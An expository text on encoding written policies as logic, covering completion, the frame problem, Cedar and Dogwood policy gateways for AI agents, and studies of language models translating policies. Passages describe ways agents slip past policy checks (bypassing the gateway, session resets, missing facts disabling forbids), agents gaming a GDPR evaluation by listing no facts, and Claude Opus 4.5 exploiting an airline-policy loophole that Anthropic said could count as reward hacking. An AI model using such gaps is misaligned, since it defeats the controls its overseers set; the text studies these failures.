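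Grounds may also appear in another document. Sergot and colleagues remark that finding every legal provision relevant to a case is notoriously hard. An airline's cancellation page might state the company's whole policy, while a consumer-protection law gives passengers further rights. Completing the page alone would make the program refuse cancellations that the airline must accept. The encoder could not find the mistake by inspecting the formulas, because they accurately represent the only document the encoder had.

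Exceptions raise a different difficulty. Let *f* mean that the customer has flown part of the trip, and suppose that such customers may not cancel. Adding *f* → ¬*c* to the completed rule creates a contradiction for anyone who has both flown and has a ground. Kowalski describes how to remove it. The encoder adds "and not *f*" to the condition of every rule that permits cancellation, and then completes the result:

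*c* ↔ ((*w* ∨ *a* ∨ *b* ∨ *i*) ∧ ¬*f*)

Five yes-or-no facts have 32 possible combinations. This formula allows cancellation in 15 of them and rules it out in the other 17, without contradiction.

Kowalski's example shows how easily an encoder can get the direction of an exception wrong. The act lets a minister deprive people of citizenship in certain situations, but not unless the minister is satisfied that letting them remain citizens would be against the public good. Someone might translate this restriction as "if the minister deprives a person of citizenship, the minister is satisfied". Given a report that the minister has deprived someone of citizenship, the program would then infer that the minister was satisfied, so the rule would never restrict the minister. Kowalski instead makes the minister's satisfaction a condition of each permission, so the program allows deprivation only when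 that condition is met.

A few exceptions limit facts that no rule defines. Under the act, a person isn't "ordinarily resident" in the country while there in breach of immigration law, but the program mostly gets residence from the user, not from a rule that the encoder could amend. Kowalski's solution is to add the exception to every other rule that relies on residence. He acknowledges that finding all of these rules in a long text is harder than finding the rules with a given conclusion. If an encoder missed one, an unlawful resident could still qualify under it.

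Most of the act defines who is a citizen, so completing it doesn't raise the choice between natural liberty and residual prohibition. Governatori calls the 1986 program seminal but considers it a severe limitation that the program doesn't reason about duties and permissions. In a policy for agents, the encoder has to choose between completing the permissions, which gives residual prohibition, and completing the prohibitions, which gives natural liberty.

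Completing both lists for the same action doesn't work. If cancellation is allowed exactly when a ground holds and prohibited exactly when the customer has flown a segment, the encoding contradicts itself in 16 of the 32 combinations. In 15 of these, the customer has a ground and has flown a segment. In the other, the remaining case discussed earlier, she has no ground and hasn't flown a segment, so the list of permissions makes *c* false and the list of prohibitions makes it true.

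### What an action leaves unchanged

So far the rules have described what is permitted at a single moment. An encoding that also describes what an agent's tools do has the same gap across time. The rule "If the agent cancels a reservation, that reservation is cancelled afterwards" is one-way, and it leaves everything else free to change. If the agent cancels Ada's reservation and Z3 is used to check whether Ben's active reservation could end up cancelled too, it returns "sat", meaning the encoding allows it.

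The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the general challenge as representing the effects of an action without listing a large number of obvious non-effects. With 20 tools and 50 fields in each record, an author could need nearly a thousand separate statements to list every field that each tool leaves unchanged.

An alternative is to state which actions could have caused a given change. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, by Lenhart Schubert, cites an example from Andrew Haas (1987). If a robot is holding an object before an action and isn't holding it afterwards, the action must have been putting that object down. This completes the rule that putting an object down makes the robot stop holding it, by adding that no other action does.

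Reiter, who had introduced the closed-world assumption, combined both halves in what he called successor-state axioms. To derive one for cancelled reservations, let *C*(*r*, *s*) mean that reservation *r* is cancelled in situation *s*, and let do(*x*, *s*) be the situation after action *x*. Suppose an agent can cancel one reservation, cancel everything a customer owns, or reinstate a reservation. The effect rules are:

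- *x* = cancel(*r*) → *C*(*r*, do(*x*, *s*))
- *x* = cancelAll(*p*) ∧ Owner(*r*, *p*) → *C*(*r*, do(*x*, *s*))
- *x* = reinstate(*r*) → ¬*C*(*r*, do(*x*, *s*))

The derivation collects causes in the same way that completion collects grounds. Let *M* stand for "*x* cancels *r*, or cancels everything that *r*'s owner has booked", and let *U* stand for "*x* reinstates *r*". If these are the only ways for the status to change, then

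¬*C*(*r*, *s*) ∧ *C*(*r*, do(*x*, *s*)) → *M*

*C*(*r*, *s*) ∧ ¬*C*(*r*, do(*x*, *s*)) → *U*

In other words, a reservation that becomes cancelled must have gone through *M*, and one that stops being cancelled must have gone through *U*. Provided that no action does both, these statements and the effect rules combine into a single axiom:

*C*(*r*, do(*x*, *s*)) ↔ *M* ∨ (*C*(*r*, *s*) ∧ ¬*U*)

A reservation is cancelled after an action if and only if the action cancelled it, or it was already cancelled and the action didn't reinstate it. When the agent cancels Ada's reservation, the action neither cancels Ben's (*M* is false) nor reinstates it (*U* is false), so Ben's status stays the same, and Z3 now returns "unsat" if someone checks whether it could have changed. As with Clark's completion, the encoding must also state that different names refer to different things, or the solver could treat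 the two reservations as one. The author writes one axiom for each field, so 50 axioms replace the roughly one thousand separate statements.

Reiter had proposed a more direct approach in 1980, a default rule that facts persist unless there is reason to conclude they changed. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that this rule remained untested and suspect for years. Later work on logic programming and solvers vindicated it, and it became the basis for important applications.

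Software developers have the same problem when they specify a procedure by what must be true before and after it runs. If the specification for a seat upgrade requires only that the passenger is in business class afterwards, a procedure can satisfy it and still delete her baggage allowance. *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) adapts the AI solution. For each property, the specification lists the procedures that can change it, so that a procedure changes only what it has to.

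These axioms can be wrong in the same way as a completed list of grounds. If another department can also cancel reservations, an axiom that mentions only the agent's actions will imply that Ben's reservation is still active after that department has cancelled it. Haas's robot example likewise assumes that nobody can take the object out of the robot's grip.

Giving an AI agent an objective raises a problem that Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) say seems related to the frame problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, they imagine a robot whose task is to move a box across a room. If the robot gets its reward only for moving the box, it may knock over a vase in its way, because an objective that covers one aspect of the environment may give no weight to the rest. A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but couldn't foresee everything else that the robot might damage. Penalising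 every difference from the room's initial state would make the robot resist all change, including changes that it didn't cause.

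## Policy languages that refuse what no rule permits

Completion adds the "only if" half of a rule to the encoding. Access-control systems, which decide who may open a file or call a program, usually put that half in the procedure that applies the rules instead. The procedure refuses any request that no rule permits.

In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Glaser suggested basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, an idea known by 1975 as fail-safe defaults. The reasoning is that in any large system somebody will forget to write a rule for some file. If users need permission to open it, the file stays closed and someone who needs it soon complains. But if users can open anything not prohibited, the people who can read the file have little reason to report the mistake. Similarly, a customer will phone to argue if the airline wrongly refuses a cancellation, but will probably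 keep quiet if it grants one that the policy rules out.

### How Cedar decides

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. Each Cedar rule begins with `permit` or `forbid`. It specifies who is asking, what they want to do and what they want to do it to, and it can add conditions in a `when` or `unless` clause. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) gives the procedure for combining the rules. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit matches it and no forbid does, and denies every other request:

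allowed ↔ (some permit matches) ∧ ¬(some forbid matches)

This rule has the same form as the completed cancellation rule with its exception for customers who have already flown. But Cedar applies it to every set of rules, so nobody has to write it or regenerate it when the rules change.

The airline's four grounds become four permits. The record called `context` holds the facts about a request.

```
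permit (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
when { context.hours <= 24 };

permit (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
when { context.airlineCancelled };

permit (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
when { context.cabin == "business" };

permit (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
when { context.insuranceCoversReason };
```

Suppose three customers ask to cancel. None has insurance, and their flights are running as scheduled.

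- The first booked an economy seat 10 hours ago. The first permit matches, so Cedar allows the cancellation.
- The second booked an economy seat 30 hours ago. No permit matches, so Cedar denies it.
- The third booked a business-class seat 30 hours ago. The third permit matches, so Cedar allows it.

The permits contain no more than the one-way rules that let the 30-hour cancellation pass a consistency test. Cedar's procedure does the rest.

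Cedar's documentation calls a refusal an implicit deny when no permit policy matches the request, and an explicit deny when a forbid policy does. IAM, AWS's older system for controlling access to its cloud services, uses the same two terms. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* says that IAM also denies by default and lets prohibitions override permissions.

XACML, an older standard for access policies, can return "deny" if a rule prohibits the request and "not applicable" if no rule matches it. The program that queried the policy must then decide how to handle "not applicable". Two programs could therefore treat the 30-hour customer differently under the same policy, unless the policy's author has chosen a way of combining rules that returns "deny" when no rule matches.

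### Prohibitions under default deny

Even under default deny, an exception to a permission has to appear somewhere in the rules. A business-class customer who has flown part of her trip matches the third permit, so Cedar will allow her to cancel unless a forbid applies.

The exclusion of late economy cancellations looks more dispensable, since Cedar already refuses them. But an implicit deny lasts only until somebody adds a permit that matches. Suppose the agent keeps failing to correct names and add bags because nobody wrote permits for those tools. A colleague fixes this with one rule:

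```
permit (principal, action, resource)
when { context.status == "active" };
```

The 30-hour economy booking is active, so this rule permits the agent to cancel it. The four cancellation permits haven't changed, and someone who rereads them will find nothing wrong.

*Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the Cedar policy language, describes forbid rules as guardrails that apply regardless of what permit rules allow. In AWS's example of a photo-sharing site, a user accidentally gives a friend access to a private photo of a receipt, but a site-wide forbid rule still blocks the friend.

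The obvious forbid for the airline is wrong, though:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
when { context.hours > 24 };
```

It blocks the business-class customer at 30 hours, and would block an insured one too, because a forbid overrides every permit. This is the same mistake as giving each ground its own converse. A solver at least reports the contradiction as "unsat", whereas Cedar resolves the conflict by refusing the customer. No permit can make an exception to a forbid, so the forbid has to include all four grounds itself:

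```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
unless {
  context.hours <= 24 || context.airlineCancelled ||
  context.cabin == "business" || context.insuranceCoversReason
};
```

The table shows the three requests under each set of rules. The last two columns include the broad permit.

| Request | Four permits | Broad permit added | With the 24-hour forbid | With the four-ground forbid |
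|---|---|---|---|---|
| economy, 10 hours | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| economy, 30 hours | deny | **allow** | deny | deny |
| business class, 30 hours | allow | allow | **deny** | allow |

The drawback is that the forbid repeats the list of grounds. Like a completed formula, it has to change whenever the airline adds a ground, or it will block customers who rely on the new one. Being blocked is annoying, but those customers will complain, and the airline can correct the forbid.

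A more serious weakness of forbids is that a missing fact can disable them. If a rule tries to read a fact that isn't there, it produces an error and Cedar ignores the rule, which Cedar's security guide tells developers to keep in mind. Ignoring a permit usually results in a refusal, but ignoring a forbid can let through a request it should have blocked. If the booking's age is missing, the four-ground forbid produces an error at its first comparison, and the broad permit then allows the cancellation.

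One Cloud Please, a personal blog, shows how to avoid this by testing first whether the fact exists. For the airline, the first ground inside the forbid becomes

```
(context has hours && context.hours <= 24)
```

and the other three need the same treatment. The blog also suggests that the application could refuse any request whose evaluation produced an error. Cedar's validator helps as well, since it checks that every attribute a rule mentions appears in a declared schema, as *AutoCedar* (2026) explains.

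Cedar's error handling is another reason to keep the four permits separate. If an author joined them into one rule with "or", a missing booking age could disable the whole rule and stop a business-class customer from cancelling.

### What agent systems do when no rule matches

Amazon sells a Cedar-based checker for AI agents, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It runs in a gateway between the agent and its tools. Once a company attaches a policy to the gateway, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

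The company can also choose a mode called LOG_ONLY, which AWS recommends for testing. In this mode the gateway records its decisions without enforcing them, so it would log a denial for the 30-hour customer, but the agent would still cancel her booking.

When an agent asks which tools are available, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always refuse. This keeps the agent from attempting calls that can't succeed, but it may also weaken the old argument that people quickly notice a missing permission. If nobody wrote a permit for name corrections, the agent never sees the tool for making them, so it never calls it and no denial appears in the log.

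Other systems differ in where they state the default and whether a forbid always overrides a permit. PolicyLayer's *AWS just made the case for deterministic policy at the MCP gateway* shows a rule file for a competing product in which the line `"default": "deny"` comes before the rules. A reviewer can see the closure rule by reading that file alone, whereas Cedar's rules don't show it. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a service built on Cedar that also denies a request when no permit applies. In that service, however, a configured priority determines whether a forbid overrides a permit, so a policy author can't assume that a forbid will override a later permit.

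In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) let whoever deploys the system choose whether to allow or refuse actions that the rules don't decide. Their program, FORGE, records an agent's messages, tool calls and results, and checks each proposed action against rules in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. The rules can derive "allow" or "deny" for an action, and FORGE denies the action if they derive both. If they derive neither, FORGE applies the deployment's default.

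Palumbo and colleagues encoded the airline policy from *τ²-Bench*, and their cancellation rule states the exclusion outright. In simplified form, with `:-` meaning "if", it is

```
Deny(x) :- Cancels(x, r), not HasGround(r).
```

Further rules define `HasGround` by the four grounds, and another prohibition covers customers who have already flown. The rule refuses the 30-hour customer under either default, so it suits a document that closes some lists and leaves others open. The deployment can allow harmless actions by default while the rules still close the cancellation list. However, FORGE treats anything it can't derive as false, so a missing insurance record leads to a refusal.

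Prohibitions can also leave cases uncovered. In another policy, Palumbo and colleagues wanted to stop an agent from sending data to addresses that came from untrusted text. Their rule refused a message if any of its destinations lacked a trusted source. A message with an empty destination field has no address to fail this test, so they added a second rule to refuse it.

### Rules about the order of tool calls

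Cedar evaluates each request separately, as InfoQ (2026) points out, so it can't express a rule such as "get approval first" unless another program tracks approvals. Dogwood, a newer AWS language that extends Cedar, adds conditions on what has already happened in the agent's session. AWS's *Temporal policies* confirms that Dogwood keeps Cedar's default of allowing a request only if a permit applies and no forbid overrides it.

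AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* works through a bank's rules for its customer-service agent. One rule forbids the agent to start a transfer unless it has verified the caller's identity for the same account within the previous 15 minutes. AWS translates this rule into a permit that allows transfers if such a verification took place.

The written rule makes verification necessary for a transfer but doesn't make it sufficient. The permit makes verification sufficient, and default deny makes it necessary as long as no other permit covers transfers. If somebody later adds a broader permit, the agent can make a transfer for a caller it hasn't verified.

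AWS encodes a very similar rule as a forbid instead. Its rule requires a supervisor's approval within the last 30 minutes for refunds above $500, and the encoding is a forbid with an `unless` clause, which a later permit can't override. AWS's stated convention is that rules granting something become permits and rules limiting something become forbids, so the transfer rule should probably have been a forbid too. But a forbid alone would leave the agent without permission to make any transfers, so the bank needs both a permit and a forbid.

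Default deny also applies to the earlier identity check, which is itself a tool call. If no rule permits the check, the gateway refuses it and records an error. The transfer rule requires a successful verification, so no caller could then satisfy it. AWS warns policy authors that any earlier action a rule relies on needs its own permit.

Dogwood's history covers only the current session, so each new session starts with an empty one. The program that calls the gateway supplies the session's ID. This is safe for the transfer permit, because the agent has to verify the caller again in a new session. It is less safe for the bank's forbid on a fourth attempted refund to an account within an hour, because the count restarts with each session. AWS acknowledges that such limits don't restrict a caller's total activity. A new session doesn't weaken the forbid on refunds above $500, which blocks them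 until the session's history contains a supervisor's approval.

The airline's 24-hour ground can't be checked from session history either, since a customer will usually have booked in an earlier session or on a website. The booking's age has to come from the reservation record.

### What authoring checks can find

AWS checks new Cedar rules before they take effect. A first pass confirms that the tools and parameters they mention exist. A second translates the rules into formulas for a solver and looks for logical errors. In AWS's examples it finds:

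- a discount rule that applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order
- a refund rule that requires a customer to have both gold and platinum status, which nobody can
- a forbid on refunds under $500 that cancels out a permit for refunds under $100

The tool can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, an author adds a condition to an exception for limited-edition products. The new version allows an order for 73 of them that the old one refused, and the tool labels it "more permissive", even though the change looks stricter. The same comparison should flag the colleague's broad permit, since it lets the agent cancel more bookings than before. Someone still has to recognise that the airline didn't want those extra cancellations.

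The other checks would probably miss both of the airline's mistakes. The broad permit doesn't match every request, because it requires an active booking. The 24-hour forbid doesn't completely override the business-class permit, which still applies during the first 24 hours. The forbid does make that permit redundant, so a check for redundant rules, which AWS mentions, could produce a warning.

No logical check can catch a rule that is coherent but differs from the document. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has an example in which the requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less" and the permit allows only amounts below $500. Under default deny, a refund of exactly $500 is refused. If the author had typed an extra zero instead, the gateway would have allowed refunds of nearly $5,000. AWS warns that validating a Dogwood rule doesn't confirm that it matches what its author meant, and leaves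 that judgment to the person responsible for the document.

Palumbo and colleagues compare the formal rules with the source text. They check coverage, which means that at least one formal rule represents each written requirement, and faithfulness, which means that the written requirements justify each formal rule. These are sensible tests for omitted sentences and invented rules. But an unstated exclusion isn't a written requirement, so a translation that contains only the four permissions could pass both.

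A strict faithfulness check might even reject the correct prohibition, because the cancellation list contains no sentence forbidding other customers to cancel. Palumbo and colleagues also suggest asking under what conditions the rules would block a sensitive action. If a policy contained only permissions and allowed everything else by default, the answer for cancellations would be "never", which a reviewer could hardly overlook.

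### What permits and forbids don't reach

A default applies only to requests that reach the checker. AWS's gateway controls the tool calls that pass through it, and FORGE controls the actions that its developers have connected to it. If the airline's agent can also reach the booking database through a script that bypasses the checker, no rule will stop it from making a late cancellation that way. The policy usually doesn't cover what the agent says either, so an agent that can't cancel the 30-hour booking can still tell the customer that it has cancelled it.

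Duties are harder to express, because these systems answer a request with yes or no and don't start actions themselves. The airline's agent must transfer the conversation to a human if the customer has flown part of the trip. A forbid can prevent the cancellation, but it can't make the agent transfer the conversation. AWS gives the example of an instruction to remove social security numbers from a complaint before storing it. The gateway can refuse to file the complaint, but it can't edit the text. An author can express a duty only if it is a precondition for another action. For instance, the duty to get a customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking can become a condition on the change.

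AWS's authoring tool puts rules that it can't express on a separate list for a person to handle. Under default deny, if a permission on that list is ignored, the gateway keeps refusing the action, but ignoring a ban can leave the action allowed. One of AWS's examples is a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays, which Dogwood can't express because it can't look up the day of the week. If the bank has a general permit for wire transfers and nobody enforces the ban another way, the agent can make transfers on a Sunday.

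## How language models handle unstated cases

In these systems, some language models translate a policy document into formal rules, and others work as agents with the same document in their instructions. If a model leaves out an exclusion when translating, the rules repeat the mistake for every customer until someone corrects them. An agent may misread the policy with one customer and follow it with the next.

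### Translating a policy and back

In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) judged a model's translations against the original policies. They had the model explain each of 587 access policies for Amazon's cloud in plain English, then rebuild the policy from that explanation alone in a fresh conversation. They counted how often the rebuilt policy was equivalent to the original, meaning that both allow exactly the same requests.

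Non-reasoning models rebuilt between 15.4% and 45.8% of the policies correctly, while most reasoning models rebuilt between 86.4% and 93.7%. Claude was an outlier, and the lowest score among the reasoning models was 36.0%. Grok 3, now an old model, scored highest.

The equivalence check has two halves. If *P* is the original policy and *P*′ the rebuilt one, a program looks for a request that satisfies

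*P* ∧ ¬*P*′

which the original allows and the rebuilt policy refuses, and for one that satisfies

¬*P* ∧ *P*′

which the original refuses and the rebuilt policy allows. The policies are equivalent only if both searches fail. A request of the first kind shows that the translation is too strict, and a request of the second kind shows that it is too loose. The score merges the two. The table applies the check to four possible encodings of the airline's cancellation rule.

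| Encoding | Allows a cancellation it should refuse | Refuses a cancellation it should allow | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four grounds, remaining cases excluded | no | no | yes |
| all four grounds, remaining cases allowed | **yes** | no | no |
| insurance ground missing, remaining cases excluded | no | **yes** | no |
| business-class ground missing, any insurance accepted | **yes** | **yes** | no |

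The second encoding lets every customer cancel, and the third wrongly refuses a few insured customers, but each counts as one failure. So the gap between 45.8% and 93.7% shows that the best reasoning model made fewer errors, but we can't tell from it whether the model left out fewer prohibitions.

Vatsa and colleagues' test also makes unstated exclusions easy to handle, because Amazon's policy language denies anything that no rule allows. A model that reproduces only the permissions therefore reproduces the unstated exclusions too. It loses marks for omitting a prohibition only if the original policy stated that prohibition explicitly.

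The same models did poorly at predicting which requests a policy would allow. Given a policy with ten requests it allows and ten it refuses, they labelled 59.1% to 67.9% of the requests correctly, when guessing would get about half right. Finding an unstated exclusion requires working out what a policy's clauses permit together. A model may be able to rebuild a policy without doing this, by restating the clauses one at a time.

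### Scoring the two errors separately

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), Claude translated written policies into Rego, another policy language, either directly or through a pipeline that broke each policy into parts and checked the result. The paper reports separate results for positive tests, which use requests the policy should allow, and negative tests, which use requests it should refuse. The direct method produced usable output for only 77 of 372 policies. Eleven of those 77 failed the positive tests and 3 failed the negative ones. With the pipeline, 6 of the same policies failed the positive tests and 2 failed the negative ones.

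On these figures, direct translation errs towards refusing too much. But the comparison makes the results on negative tests look better than they are, since a policy that refuses everything passes every negative test. The comparison also covers only the fifth of the policies that the direct method could handle, which were probably the easier ones.

Newer models rarely write invalid code, but their policies' decisions are less reliable. In *Reparo* (2026), models wrote access policies from the contents of software repositories and repaired them using a validator. After repair, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid, but their decisions agreed with independently generated answers only 82.0% to 86.5% of the time in Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% in Rego. In *AutoCedar*, 89.0% of the system's policies were equivalent to the reference, compared with 66.0% of directly generated ones. This comparison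 also doesn't separate invalid code from wrong decisions.

### A medical policy that permits by default

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into the policy language Cedar. Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules. Cedar's tools check them for syntax errors, conflicts and rules that can never have an effect, while a second language model judges whether they match the text. Gemini 3 Pro then revises the rules using the results of both checks.

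Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents read and update electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used an 88-rule policy that other researchers had written for it. Those researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues added further rules, which Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed from the other team's software, and replayed recorded agent runs through the whole set.

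The published rules begin with a permit that matches every request:

```
permit (principal, action, resource);
```

This line cancels Cedar's default deny. Only a forbid policy can now stop an action, so the encoding permits whatever the translating model didn't explicitly forbid.

A comment in the published rules describes a gap of this kind. The policy allows the use of health information only for patient care. An earlier encoding listed forbidden purposes, so it accepted any purpose missing from the list, including "research" and "audit". The current encoding blocks every stated purpose other than "patient care".

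As in the airline example, a missing fact can also keep a forbid rule from applying. If the facts about the session are absent, the rule forbidding unconfirmed changes to a record doesn't match, so the permit rule allows the change.

In the experiment, though, the encoding was strict. On the ordinary tasks, which were not designed to provoke violations, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. On the adversarial tasks, they blocked all 99 such runs. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get explicit confirmation before any change. Each fired 416 times.

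Mondl and colleagues take the high block rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. They are probably right, but an encoding that blocked every change to a record would have scored even higher. They measured coverage but not whether agents could still do their work, though they acknowledge that overly narrow policies lead developers to switch protections off. Block rates also reveal little about missing prohibitions, because a run counts as blocked if any rule stops it, even if many others are missing.

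### Two kinds of "not"

A translator also has to decide what "not" means when the facts don't show whether a statement is true. The programmers who encoded the British Nationality Act used both negation as failure and classical negation, which requires someone to establish that a statement is false.

*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) found models confusing them. A drafting model took one article at a time from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and wrote a short scenario, a set of formal rules and a list of facts. Four other models scored the result out of 100, and the drafting model revised it until the average passed a threshold, initially set at 70. The team collected 400 passing samples. Six annotators picked the 120 that seemed clearest and sorted them into good and bad cases, which a legal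 expert then reviewed.

One bad case concerns Article 9, which restricts the use of health data and other sensitive information unless an exception applies. To establish that no exception applies, the drafted rule requires the facts to include eight separate negative statements, such as "no vital interests basis" and "no research archiving basis". Lawyers would assume each exception is absent until someone establishes it.

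The program still reached the right result because the drafting model had supplied all eight negative facts. Nguyen and colleagues object that the rule puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. The rule could also let through processing that the law prohibits. If a further rule bans the processing only when the program has derived "no exception applies", a single missing negative fact would stop it from deriving the ban.

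Other bad cases were too loose or too strict for different reasons. In one scenario, an outside health provider may lawfully examine a company's workers, but the encoding also let the company's personnel department use the detailed medical results. In another, the encoding made a customer's right to her data depend on whether the company had verified her identity, when verification affects only when the company should hand the data over.

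The team also found agents exploiting the set-up. The program treats every unstated fact as not established, so an agent could list no facts and still get the result "false" when that was the expected label. The models that scored the samples had passed all 120 of these samples, so a second model's approval is weak evidence that an encoding excludes the right cases.

### Following a stated reading of "not"

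Confusing the two negations matters less if a model can follow an explicit instruction about which to use. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do so, using 120 small sets of rules turned into English sentences. Each prompt named one of four established readings of "not", and solvers supplied the correct answers.

The readings lead to different answers when rules form a loop. Suppose again that an agent may cancel when it may not rebook, and may rebook when it may not cancel. There are two consistent ways to settle the loop. In one, the agent may cancel but not rebook, and in the other, it may rebook but not cancel. Whether the agent may cancel therefore depends on the reading.

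| Reading of "not" | Answer |
|---|---|
| negation as failure, as in Prolog | the search never ends |
| well-founded | undefined |
| credulous (true in at least one consistent solution) | yes |
| sceptical (true in every consistent solution) | no |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly under all four readings. The older o4-mini scored 98% to 100% on three of the readings and 81% on the well-founded one, where it tended to answer "false" when the correct answer was "undefined". Three open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%. When the researchers changed only the order of the rules, these three models changed their answers in more than half of the cases, while Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did.

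When the prompt did not specify a reading, the two strongest models agreed on all 120 items. They gave a definite answer only if the loop had a consistent solution and every solution led to the same answer. Otherwise they replied that the answer could not be determined.

These results are encouraging for anyone who plans to tell a model how to treat unstated cases, but they don't cover the airline's problem. All four readings treat an unsupported statement as false when the rules contain no loop. The cancellation list has no loop, so all four lead to refusing the customer with the three-week-old economy booking. The test didn't include the reading that leaves her case open, which is how Z3 treats one-way rules. It also didn't ask models to decide for themselves whether a list of grounds is complete.

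The weaker models improved when they only translated the English into a logic program and left the reasoning to a solver. On 44 sets of rules under the well-founded reading, their scores rose from 59% to 95%, from 49% to 74% and from 62% to 89%. But the English sentences followed the rules closely, so the models had no unstated exclusions to recover.

### Policies as answer set programs

In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) apply the same division of labour to more realistic policies. Claude Opus 4.7 translates each policy once into an answer set program, which by default treats whatever it can't derive as false. For each question, a smaller model extracts the facts and a solver works out the answer. The researchers tested four open-weight models as the smaller model, comparing this method with putting the whole policy in the model's prompt.

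| Task | Accuracy with the policy in the prompt | Accuracy with the solver |
|---|---|---|
| airline ticket and baggage costs | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| salary rules for basketball trades | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

The solver helped with calculation and interacting conditions. It made no real difference on the workplace rules, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs, where the hard part is judging what happened.

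On income tax, all four models scored exactly 31% with the solver, although they ranged from 8 to 120 billion parameters. That suggests the limit came from something they shared, most likely the translated program. Nair and colleagues say that translation by a language model doesn't guarantee complete coverage and that some of their programs have known gaps.

This kind of logic was chosen partly because a policy may lack explicit rules for every outcome, so the program needs defaults to give an answer. Those defaults can hide a gap, because a refusal looks the same whether the policy requires it or the translator omitted a ground for approval. Accuracy also doesn't show the direction of the errors. In the basketball task, which is to identify trades that break the rules, a missed violation and a false accusation each count as one wrong answer.

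### Reference answers with the same gap

The reliability of a model's score depends on the quality of the reference encodings used to grade it. Researchers often test translation into logic on FOLIO, a set of short stories with conclusions to check, and MALLS, a set of sentences and formulas generated by GPT-4. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 275 FOLIO entries and 100 MALLS entries and found that about 42% of the formulas in each sample were wrong. They also judged 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries ambiguous, meaning that someone could defend two formulas that aren't equivalent.

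Brunello and colleagues flag sentences of the form "*X* if *P*" as a recurring ambiguity. In their example, an organisation is a non-profit if it has a charitable mission, does not distribute profits to its owners and relies mainly on donations. A reader could reasonably take this as a definition, so that an organisation without these features is not a non-profit. Unless the context clearly favours this two-way reading, they record the one-way formula *P* → *X* as the reference.

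That convention is sensible for isolated sentences, and the flag lets other researchers choose differently. But a benchmark that accepts only one formula will mark "if and only if" as an error. If it included the cancellation rule, a model would lose a point for supplying the exclusion the airline wanted and gain one for leaving it out. Brunello and colleagues themselves criticise scoring against a single reference because it penalises valid alternatives.

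The original data didn't follow the convention consistently. For the sentence "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", the MALLS formula encoded only the converse, that a relaxing vacation includes scenery and activities, which the sentence leaves unstated. The revision reverses the implication to match the sentence.

Correcting the references raised the measured accuracy of Gemma 4 31B from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO and from 66.0% to 86.0% on MALLS. On the unambiguous entries alone, it reached 82.7% and 93.9%. Most of those gains are unrelated to "if", but they show how far bad references can distort a score. Bad references may also affect training, since developers commonly train translation models on MALLS. A model trained on one-way references could learn to omit exclusions.

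### When the agent reads the policy itself

An agent with the policy in its prompt has to work out what the policy's author meant, without a formula to complete, while a customer is pressing for an answer. Reddy and colleagues' checks showed that even GPT-5.2 proposed calls that the airline policy rules out, but their results don't show how many of those calls involved an exclusion that the policy leaves unstated.

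An agent can follow every sentence of a policy and still do something its author may not have wanted, as in a case from the same family of tests. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of that model, describes a distressed customer who wants to move his flights by two days. He has a basic economy ticket, and the airline doesn't allow flight changes in that class. According to the test's answer key, the agent should refuse.

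Claude Opus 4.5 noticed a sentence under which all reservations, including basic economy, "can change cabin without changing the flights". It reasoned in two steps:

1. The agent may upgrade the ticket from basic economy to economy or business.
2. The ticket is then no longer basic economy, so the agent may change the flights.

The test scored this as a failure. Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and said it failed because the test's designers hadn't anticipated it. But it added that in other settings, finding a way around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, where a model exploits the letter of a rule or objective. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model includes a section titled "Policy loophole discovery in agentic tasks" under its results for this test.

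Whether the agent broke the rules depends partly on what "without changing the flights" means. The phrase may simply describe a cabin change, in which the passenger moves to a better seat on the same plane. If so, the agent followed the policy at each step. But the phrase may instead limit cabin changes to customers who are keeping their flights. This customer never intended to keep his, so the upgrade would have been improper from the start.

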